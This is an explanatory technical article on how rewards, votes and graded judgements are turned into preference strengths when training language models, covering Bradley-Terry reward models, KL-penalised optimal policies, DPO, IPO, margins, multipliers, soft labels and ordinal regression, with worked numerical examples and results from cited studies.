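# Turning rewards, losses and ratings into preference strengths in AI training

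## What is preference strength, and where does training need it?

Developers train an AI model on feedback by scoring or comparing its outputs, then adjusting the model to make the better outputs more probable. Preference strength is how much that adjustment should favour one output over another, as distinct from which one it should favour. Developers seldom state it outright. Instead, they set it implicitly through a formula, such as a curve that converts people's votes into scores, a logarithm, a required margin, a cap, or a division by the spread of a batch of scores. Some of these formulas follow from explicit assumptions about people or the aim of training, while developers keep using others because they work.

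Much of the research concerns large language models. These models answer a prompt by sampling from a probability distribution over possible answers, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

Suppose someone asks a model how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model initially gives each of three answers a third of the time. Answer A is six minutes, with the tip that cold water afterwards stops the cooking. Answer B is just six minutes. Answer C is twenty minutes, which gives a hard yolk. Nearly everyone would rank them A, B, C. That ranking is a reason to make A more common and C rarer, but it doesn't settle what should happen to B, because it doesn't show how close B is to A or C. If B is almost as good as A, training should make both more common. If the missing tip ruined most people's eggs, B would be nearly as bad as C, and training should make both rarer.

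### Which signals carry the size of a gap

Ordinal information gives only the order of outputs, while cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps between them. Preference training usually starts with comparisons in which a labeller sees two answers and picks one, which gives only ordinal information. Labelling forms often also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, describes five-point forms that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point forms that rule out ties. Developers often discard this extra detail. In an early project, for example, the AI company Anthropic collected eight grades of preference but trained only on which answer had won.

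Ratings of single answers, say from 1 to 5, are not guaranteed to be cardinal. A cardinal scale needs equal steps, and a rater may see a far larger difference between 1 and 2 than between 4 and 5. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that an answer rated 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as an answer rated 1. This test is slightly too strict, since a cardinal scale does not need meaningful ratios. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labellers how much money they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Dollars have equal steps if an extra dollar matters equally to the labeller at every point on the scale.

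Other rewards come from a program, such as a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, or a game that returns points. Training treats these numbers as cardinal, though the designer of the checker or game set the gaps between them. A reward with only two values is a special case, because any change to 0 and 1 that preserves their order is a stretch and a shift.

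Prediction losses are cardinal in a more definite sense. When a model learns to imitate text, its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, 1/4 gives 1.39, and 1/100 gives 4.61. Each additional 0.69 means the probability has halved. Using the loss as a reward raises the further question of whether each halving should matter equally.

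### From feedback to policy

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes its usual stages. The model first learns to imitate good example answers. It then produces pairs of answers, people choose between them, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one added layer that outputs a number, the reward r.

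Fitting a reward model turns ordinal votes into cardinal rewards, which requires an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 0.2 to 55%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 2.2 to 90%. The log-odds of a probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), reverses the sigmoid and turns 90% back into 2.2. The loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), so fitting pushes the two rewards apart, but less strongly as the gap grows.

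In the last stage the policy learns to earn reward, at a price for changing. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) for the probability under the policy in training. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy puts probability where the starting model put little. The number β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

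The egg example shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. Let A, B and C have rewards 2.2, 2 and 0, and let β be 1. Leaving the model alone gives an average reward of 1.4 with no penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 2.2 minus a penalty of log 3, about 1.1. The net is 1.1, which is worse than leaving the model alone. The best policy answers A 52% of the time, B 42% and C 6%, for a net of 1.76.

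Those percentages come from a general formula for the optimal policy:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that the formula maximises the objective. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to the distribution in the formula. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals that distribution. The proof needs only that β is positive and that the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model is finite, which always holds when the number of possible answers is finite. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution,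 control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers, by Dymetman's account, largely rediscovered it. The exponential therefore follows from the objective, although maximising an average and penalising change by KL divergence are still choices.

For two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels:

π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The optimal policy turns reward gaps into probability ratios. With β at 1, the gap of 2.2 between A and C multiplies the odds of A against C by about 9. With β at 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by more than three billion. Lowering B's reward from 2 to 0.2 keeps the ranking the same, but with β at 1 the optimal policy becomes 80% A, 11% B and 9% C. B's probability therefore falls from its initial 33%, whereas under the original rewards it rises to 42%.

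Rafailov and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to derive direct preference optimization (DPO). Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, so every policy is the optimal policy for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal which. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and log Z, being the same for both answers, drops out of that difference. Putting the expression into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

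−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

Developers can minimise this loss directly on labelled pairs, without using a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training. The sigmoid still sets the weight of each pair in the update, giving more weight to a pair the more the current policy's implied rewards favour the rejected answer.

### Do the gaps matter in practice?

Real training only approximates the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the traditional RLHF algorithm, and its newer relatives optimise stand-ins for the objective. The penalty is also becoming less common. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools have dropped it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Without the penalty, the best policy for a single prompt is to always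 give the top-scoring answer, so only the ranking of answers would affect where training ended up if it ran forever.

Training time is limited, and the gaps between rewards affect how fast training progresses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward across the answers that a model is likely to give. It proves a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit grows as the variance shrinks, and a thousandfold smaller variance makes it ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but scores all the likely answers almost alike can lead to slower training than a reward model that gets nearly every pair wrong. The paper proves this comparison only for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, but its experiments with models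 of up to 8 billion parameters support the general picture.

Gaps also matter because one set of weights has to serve all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always find the model that a developer would most prefer. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' comparison data are identical, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

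The proof matters mainly because training apparently can't improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. They also built a variant of DPO that fits the sums labellers said they would pay. Across 401 trials, the variant favoured the labeller's overall preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two models in each trial differed on only three prompts, and training adjusted only the mix between them, so the trials test the idea cleanly but are a weaker measure of its value at full scale.

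### Rankings and gambles

A monotone transform is a function that changes the size of scores but never their order, such as the square root or logarithm of positive scores. Applying one never changes a choice among guaranteed outcomes, but it can change a choice between risky options.

One option gives a sure score of 4, and the other gives an even chance of 1 or 9. All three ways of counting in the table rank 9 above 4 and 4 above 1.

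| What is averaged | Sure 4 | Even chance of 1 or 9 | Higher average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score | 4 | 5 | The gamble |
| Its square root | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Its natural logarithm | 1.39 | 1.10 | The sure 4 |

The logarithm shrinks the distance from 4 to 9 much more than the distance from 1 to 4, so the possible gain no longer makes up for the possible loss. Under the logarithm, the gamble is worth the same as a sure 3.

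A model in training constantly faces gambles of this kind. It may have to choose a method with an uncertain outcome, or its score may depend on hidden tests. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a language model is, mathematically, a collection of lotteries over answers, one for each prompt. Training on average reward compares these lotteries, which requires more than a ranking of answers.

Decision theorists have a standard way to get the missing information, which is to compare a certain outcome with a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between them when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from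 Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can then have the values 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5, but not 0, 0.5 and 1.

Replacing every utility u with a × u + b, where a is above zero, preserves which option has the highest expected (average) utility, and no other kind of change is guaranteed to do so. For language models, Whitfill and Slocum show that b may differ from prompt to prompt, but a must be the same for all of them. With a KL penalty, even changing a alters the optimal policy, because multiplying every reward by a has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight β by a. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this equivalence to absorb β into the reward. In the egg example, doubling the rewards cuts the share of the twenty-minute answer from 6% to under 1%.

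John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose preferences among lotteries obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising the average of some numerical scale. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert treats their theorem as the theoretical justification for a single numerical reward, but doubts that its conditions hold for human feedback. People's preferences change over time, including during a long labelling session, and the way an interface displays the options affects their choices.

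### Where a transform can enter

Developers can change preference strength while fitting the reward model in three ways, all of which alter the reward that the network learns. They can add a margin, which is the minimum gap the loss requires between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. They can give more weight to pairs with a strong preference, or replace the plain label "A is better" with a soft label such as 0.85. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises all three as ad hoc additions that are not based on a model of how people assign grades.

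A transform can also sit between the reward model and the policy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) leaves the fitted reward model unchanged and passes its output through a monotone curve before policy training. This preserves the ranking of answers but changes their probability ratios. When the reward model is fitted to comparisons, the data determine only the differences between rewards on the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward on one prompt fits the data equally well and leaves the optimal policy unchanged if no curve is applied. But a curve flattens high scores more than low ones, or the reverse, so its effect depends on where the scores lie. Anyone applying a curve to such rewards therefore has to choose a zero point for each prompt first.

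The last place training needs preference strength is the policy update. The algorithm gives each sampled answer a weight called its advantage, which is positive to make the answer more likely and negative to make it less likely. To compute this weight, the algorithm may subtract an average from the rewards, divide them by their spread or clip them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for instance, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Dividing by a spread that varies between prompts gives each prompt a different multiplier, which Whitfill and Slocum's result rules out.

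## Why do reward models use the logistic curve, and what does its scale measure?

The Bradley-Terry model is much older than AI training. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons, and sports analysts have long used it to rate teams. Each option has a positive strength u, and

P(A beats B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

An option three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. If r is the logarithm of the strength u, the formula becomes σ(r(A) − r(B)), the form reward models use.

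When a reward model trains on a vote between two responses, the size of the loss's slope with respect to the reward gap equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite vote. The slope is 0.5 for a vote that the model gave a 50% chance and 0.01 for one that it gave a 99% chance, so the expected vote changes the gap much less. If a share q of judges prefer A to B, the opposing votes balance when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = q, which makes the best-fitting gap log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the vote. The fitted gap is therefore the vote share on another scale, and it measures how much better A is only if the vote share also measures that.

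### Two routes to the sigmoid

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave one justification in 1959. His choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a strength, and that people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the model's use in RLHF to this rule.

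The axiom implies that odds multiply, which can be tested. If A beats B three to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C nine to one. The axiom also has a well-known weakness with near-duplicates. Suppose people split evenly between answer A and a very different answer D, and someone adds a reworded copy of A. The two versions of A would presumably share A's half of the votes, but the axiom requires each of the three answers to get a third.

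The logistic curve can also be derived from noise in judges' preferences. This derivation assumes that each judge values an answer at a common reward r plus a personal quirk, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the quirks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, with the same spread for every answer, the difference between two quirks follows a logistic distribution, and the share of judges who prefer A to B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. Judging an answer doesn't obviously resemble taking a maximum, so the main reason to use Gumbel noise here seems to be that it yields the sigmoid.

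*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents Bradley-Terry as a special case of a wider model, in which each answer has a probability distribution over quality scores and A wins when a score drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. The main text recovers Bradley-Terry by restricting these distributions to Gumbel curves of a fixed shape. The proof instead assumes directly that the difference between two scores is logistic with a scale of 1, which already implies the sigmoid. The derivation gives no new reason to choose Bradley-Terry over other models in the family.

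A 32-billion-parameter version of the wider model averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, against 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. DeepSeek had trained the Bradley-Terry model separately, so the curve was not the only difference between the two. The benchmarks also measure only whether a model picks the best answer, not whether the gaps between its scores are right.

### Where a Gaussian curve differs

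Louis Thurstone had proposed a noise model in 1927 with Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve that emerges when many small independent influences add up. That is arguably a more natural picture of a judge's quirks than Gumbel noise. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets the two models side by side. In Thurstone's,

P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

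where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve and s(A) and s(B) are the spreads of the noise on each answer.

The table shows the reward gap that each curve assigns to a given vote, with the Gaussian curve stretched to match the logistic curve's slope at 50%.

| Share preferring A | Logistic gap | Gaussian gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 |
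| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.93 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for preference rates near 50%, but it matters a lot at 99.9%, because the optimal policy turns reward gaps into probability ratios. With β at 1, the logistic gap multiplies the odds of A against B by 999, while the Gaussian gap multiplies them by 139.

Telling the curves apart in the tail would take thousands of votes on the same pair. Public chatbot rankings come close to this. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. The network compensates by pooling evidence across similar answers, but the shape of the curve near 0% and 100% remains almost entirely an assumption. Sun and colleagues say people favour the logistic curve because it fits data well and is mathematically convenient,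 and the works they cite for this are about player ratings.

### What the votes leave open

Comparing answers to the same prompt determines only the differences between their rewards, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry formula also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would make rewards comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this and got better reward models, especially where answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. But their judge was another reward model, which already scores every answer on one scale. A person might struggle to compare answers to different prompts, such as an egg recipe and a sonnet.

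The votes also don't determine the scale. Suppose two groups of judges both value A one unit above B, but the second group is more careful, so its noise has a scale of 1/2 and the first group's has a scale of 1. The first group prefers A 73% of the time and the second 88%. The Bradley-Terry fit assumes a noise scale of 1 for both, so it reports a gap of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. With β at 1, training on the first group's data multiplies the odds of A by 2.7, and training on the second group's multiplies them by 7.4. A reward gap thus measures how far apart two answers are in value, relative to the noise in judging them.

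This is harmless if the noise is the same everywhere, because a developer can adjust β to compensate. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, sets a limit on the total KL divergence instead of fixing β, so the overall scale no longer affects the result. But if judges are noisier on some prompts than on others, the multiplier differs between prompts, and no single β can correct that.

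If a single curve governs every pair of answers, comparisons can determine that curve without anyone assuming it is logistic. Kallus shows that with at least three possible answers and sufficiently varied comparisons, the votes determine the rewards up to a shift for each prompt and one overall scale. This works because reward gaps add up. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and applying any non-linear function to the gaps breaks this sum.

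### When agreement passes for intensity

A typo breaks that condition. Suppose A* is a copy of A, the good egg answer from earlier, except that it says "minuets" instead of "minutes". A judge who likes A's tone and brevity likes them just as much in A*, so those preferences cancel and almost nothing remains to outweigh the typo. If 99% of judges choose A, the fitted gap is 4.6, even if the typo barely bothers them.

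Answer C, the twenty-minute egg, had a gap of 2.2 from A, which means 90% of judges preferred A. Perhaps the other 10% like a firm yolk or didn't check the time. On this scale, the typo is about twice as bad as ruining the egg.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that large gaps produce agreement. Fitting the model means inferring large gaps from agreement, which is valid only if the noise is equally large in every comparison. Sun and colleagues list equal noise among the model's assumptions. Thurstone's formula relaxes this assumption by giving each answer its own spread, but that isn't quite enough here, because A is noisy when compared with C and hardly noisy when compared with A*. The full version of Thurstone's model handles this by including a correlation between the noise on the two answers. Even then, one vote share determines only the ratio of gap to noise. Distinguishing a small gap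 with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise requires other information, such as further comparisons or judgements of how much better an answer is.

Further comparisons can help a lot. If the rewards above were right, judges choosing between A* and C would pick C, which has the wrong time but no typo, 92% of the time. Suppose 88% of them actually pick A*. Fitting one reward per answer to all three votes, with equal numbers of judges on each pair, gives a gap of about 2.35 for the typo and 3.75 for the wrong time. No single set of Bradley-Terry rewards matches all three votes, and the fit now predicts 91% for A against A* instead of 99%. But it correctly ranks the wrong time as the more serious fault. The error is therefore worst when a trivial flaw appears only next to its own correction, as it would if someone built training pairs by inserting small mistakes into good answers.

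*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model a local approximation to a complex feedback process and says it does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. That seems a fair defence of using the model, but it does not justify treating a gap of 4.6 as twice as important as one of 2.3.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, raise a different objection, which concerns what log-odds do near certainty. They write the aim of preference training as maximising

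average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed pool of opponents, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, the optimal policy is the same one that RLHF and DPO aim for. Seen this way, the log-odds are one choice of Ψ among many, and a peculiar one: they make a rise from 99% to 99.9% worth as much as a rise from 50% to 91%.

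When 100% of people prefer one answer, the log-odds are infinite. The optimal policy never gives the other answer, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair. Unanimity may be rare in the whole population, but it is common in small samples. A single vote is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer A, three votes will all go to A about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is partly protected because developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from fitting infinite reward gaps. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early can still limit the damage.

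Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. Training then maximises the policy's probability of beating an answer from the pool, minus the KL penalty. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the starting policy and the pool both give each of them half the time, and everyone prefers A. An answer ties with itself, which counts as half a win, so A beats an answer from the pool with probability 3/4 and B does so with probability 1/4. The reward gap is therefore 1/2, and the optimal policy gives A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. If Ψ is the log-odds instead, the optimal policy gives A 100% of the time at either value of β.

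Like DPO, IPO can train directly on labelled pairs. Let h be the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count each pair twice, once with the winner first and a target for h of 1/β, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

(h − 1/(2β))²

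The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, while the IPO loss falls until h reaches 1/(2β) and then rises. In toy experiments with three answers and one vote on each pair, DPO moved all the probability to the overall winner at every β tested. IPO stayed closer to the starting policy when β was larger.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained language models on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained with DPO and IPO both scored significantly lower on unrelated tests of mathematics and common sense, so bounding the reward was not enough by itself to preserve the models' original abilities.

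IPO's objective has a plain meaning as a win rate against a reference policy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that such a win rate can be estimated without assuming Bradley-Terry. However, the rewards then depend on the opponents. With the earlier egg rewards of 2.2 for A and 2 for B, A leads B by 0.05 in win rate against a pool split evenly between the two, but by only 0.02 against a pool of hard-boiled answers. IPO also doesn't solve the typo problem, because it still measures agreement, even though it caps the reward for it. In the two-answer setting, its gap is the vote share minus one half, which makes the typo worth 0.49 and the ruined egg 0.40.

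### How strong preferences make a fit fragile

Reward gaps are also hard to estimate when the vote is nearly unanimous. A small error in the vote share p is multiplied by about 1/(p(1 − p)) in the log-odds. An error of one percentage point shifts the gap by about 0.04 when the vote is near 50%, and by about 1 when it is near 99%. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

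Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how such errors spread to pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose X beats Y 99% of the time in the data, Y beats Z 2% of the time, and nobody has compared X with Z. Two training runs both learn the 2% correctly, but one puts X over Y at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. Bradley-Terry then predicts that X beats Z 99.5% of the time in the first run and 50% in the second. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth, symmetric curve running from 0 to 1 has this sensitivity. A Gaussian curve barely helps in this example, giving predictions of 95% and 50%.

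Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of samples, while the second's win rate against a third varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the trained models' preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these swings fell outside the regions where the theory predicts them, so the experiment supports the general warning better than the exact formula. They tentatively attribute the unpredicted swings to biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation.

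### Does the wrong curve do harm?

Simulations suggest that assuming a logistic curve can produce worse policies if the true curve is different enough. Kallus generated votes from a known reward and gradually replaced the logistic curve with one that is nearly flat around zero. In the most extreme case, a reward gap of 1 gives a 56% preference and a gap of 2 gives 94%. Across 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 pairs each, the policies from DPO, which assumes a logistic curve, got worse as the true curve departed from the logistic. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout, including when the logistic was correct.

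*Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two simulated control environments. When the true curve was a straight line, most methods that assumed a logistic curve did significantly worse, including PPO with a fitted reward model and an online form of DPO. The paper's own method, which uses only the direction of each estimated preference, still performed well. Both studies chose curves far from the logistic, and neither tested which curve human judges follow.

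The logistic curve doesn't matter for some uses. Sun and colleagues define order consistency as agreement between a reward model's ranking and the judges' choices, and argue that this is enough when the model is used to pick the best output. Bradley-Terry training aims for order consistency, as does a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, then uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

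They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two datasets, again with another reward model as judge. The classifiers generally performed better and were more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry performed better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The test was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers (here 500) and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Any order-preserving transform of the rewards leads to the same selection, so this test cannot detect whether the gaps between rewards are the wrong size, which matters in training with a KL penalty.

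## How do reward models use judgements of how much better an answer is?

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can avoid the typo problem, because a judge can prefer the corrected answer every time and still call the difference slight. Developers have four main ways to train a reward model with these labels. They can subtract a margin from the reward gap, scale the loss, replace the vote with a probability, or learn how large a gap each label represents.

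### A margin or a multiplier

Write g for the reward gap r(preferred) − r(rejected). The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(g), pushes the gap upwards with a strength of σ(−g).

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, subtracts a margin m inside the sigmoid, with a larger m for a stronger label:

−log σ(g − m)

With a margin m, the push on a pair with gap g becomes σ(m − g). If the margin is 3, a pair with a gap of 3 gets the same push as a pair with no gap gets under the plain loss.

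Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the number outside the logarithm instead:

−m × log σ(g)

This multiplies the push by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data.

Wang and colleagues code a judgement of "much better" as 3. For that judgement, the table gives their figures for the loss at four possible gaps, with the strength of the push in brackets.

| Gap the model assigns | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
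| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss of 2.13 in the second row. The model has ranked the pair correctly, and they worry that such a high loss could drive it away from a correct prediction. The margin loss always pushes the gap up, so this pair could cause that harm only indirectly, by damaging the model's predictions on other pairs. The two pushes in that row are also nearly equal, even though the losses are not.

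The methods differ much more in the top and bottom rows. When the model is right by 3, the margin loss pushes about three and a half times as hard as the scaled loss. When the model is wrong by 3, the scaled loss pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss, whose push cannot exceed 1. Compared with a multiplier, a margin therefore directs more of the training toward widening gaps that already have the right sign, and less toward correcting strong preferences that the model gets wrong.

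Both losses keep falling as the gap grows, so neither method sets a finite target gap for a single label. The final gap instead depends on the opposing votes, the limits of the network and when training stops.

The sizes of the margins and multipliers are largely arbitrary. *Llama 2* uses four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and compares margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The developers of INF-ORM, a reward model released in 2024, used multipliers of 10, 3 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the margin is the difference between two ratings, so ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. But margins are in units of log-odds, so a margin of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, which a three-point difference in ratings does not imply. Similarly, a multiplier of 10 makes one "much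 better" judgement count as much as ten "slightly better" ones, although no labeller gave that ratio.

### What early projects gained

Without a margin, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 79.1% of pairs with the strongest preferences and 54.5% of pairs with the weakest. Adding a margin made it more accurate on pairs whose answers were clearly different. Larger margins raised that accuracy further but lowered accuracy on pairs of similar answers. *Llama 2* adds that margins shift the distribution of rewards, and that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to this shift.

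Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the preference data grew. One plausible reason is that more data contains more indirect evidence of how much better one answer is than another. In the egg example, comparing the misspelt answer with the twenty-minute one showed which fault was worse without anyone grading the difference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using preference strength has not become standard practice.

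In its first test, the scaled loss, which uses the multiplier, did better than the plain and margin losses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on about 6,800 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The scaled loss scored 92.7%, and the other two both scored 91.5%. They also trained models starting from one that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0% by itself. Only the scaled loss improved on that score, reaching 93.7%, while the margin loss scored 93.0% and the plain loss 92.7%.

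A lead of about one point is weak evidence. For every method, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and reported the saved version of the model with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them. They also built DPO versions of the three losses. Policies trained with these scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

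### Soft labels

With a soft label p, the loss becomes

−p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g)

and the push on the gap is p − σ(g). This is positive when the model's predicted probability is below p and negative when it is above, so a soft label does set a finite target. As with vote shares, the best gap is the log-odds of the label.

For example, *Beyond Binary Preferences* assigns probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 to four grades of preference. These probabilities are evenly spaced, but the gaps they imply are about 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. The gap grows two and a half times as much from the third grade to the fourth as from the first to the second, so the last step changes the optimal policy much more. Someone choosing round probabilities could easily miss this.

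A soft label also treats the strength of a preference as if it were disagreement between judges. If every judge calls A "slightly better" than B, a label of 0.75 is the same as if a quarter of them had preferred B. This misrepresents the votes, but it can still be useful because it stops a unanimous slight preference from producing a huge reward gap. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a related benefit on pairs with strong preferences, where soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly and so helped the model learn more general features. A margin alone brought only minor gains on these pairs because their reward gaps were already large, but combining it with soft labels worked particularly well.

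### Learning where each grade begins

Statisticians have long used ordinal regression for labels that have an order but no known spacing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies it to reward models. Here g is r(A) − r(B), whichever answer wins. The method assumes that a judge perceives g plus random noise and chooses a label by comparing the result with fixed thresholds. With three grades in each direction and a tie, there are seven labels and six thresholds.

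Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A judge who perceives a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 reports a tie. A perceived gap from 0.5 to 1.5 means that A is slightly better, from 1.5 to 3 that it is better, and above 3 that it is much better. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a label with lower threshold l and upper threshold u is

σ(u − g) − σ(l − g)

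When the true gap is 2, for example, the judge calls A "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. It reports a tie 11% of the time and prefers B in the other 8%.

Training can minimise the likelihood loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. The negative derivative of the loss with respect to the gap g is σ(u − g) + σ(l − g) − 1. This is zero when g is halfway between the lower threshold l and the upper threshold u, so that midpoint is the target gap. With the thresholds above, the target is 0 for a tie, 1 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". The top grade has no finite target because it has no upper threshold.

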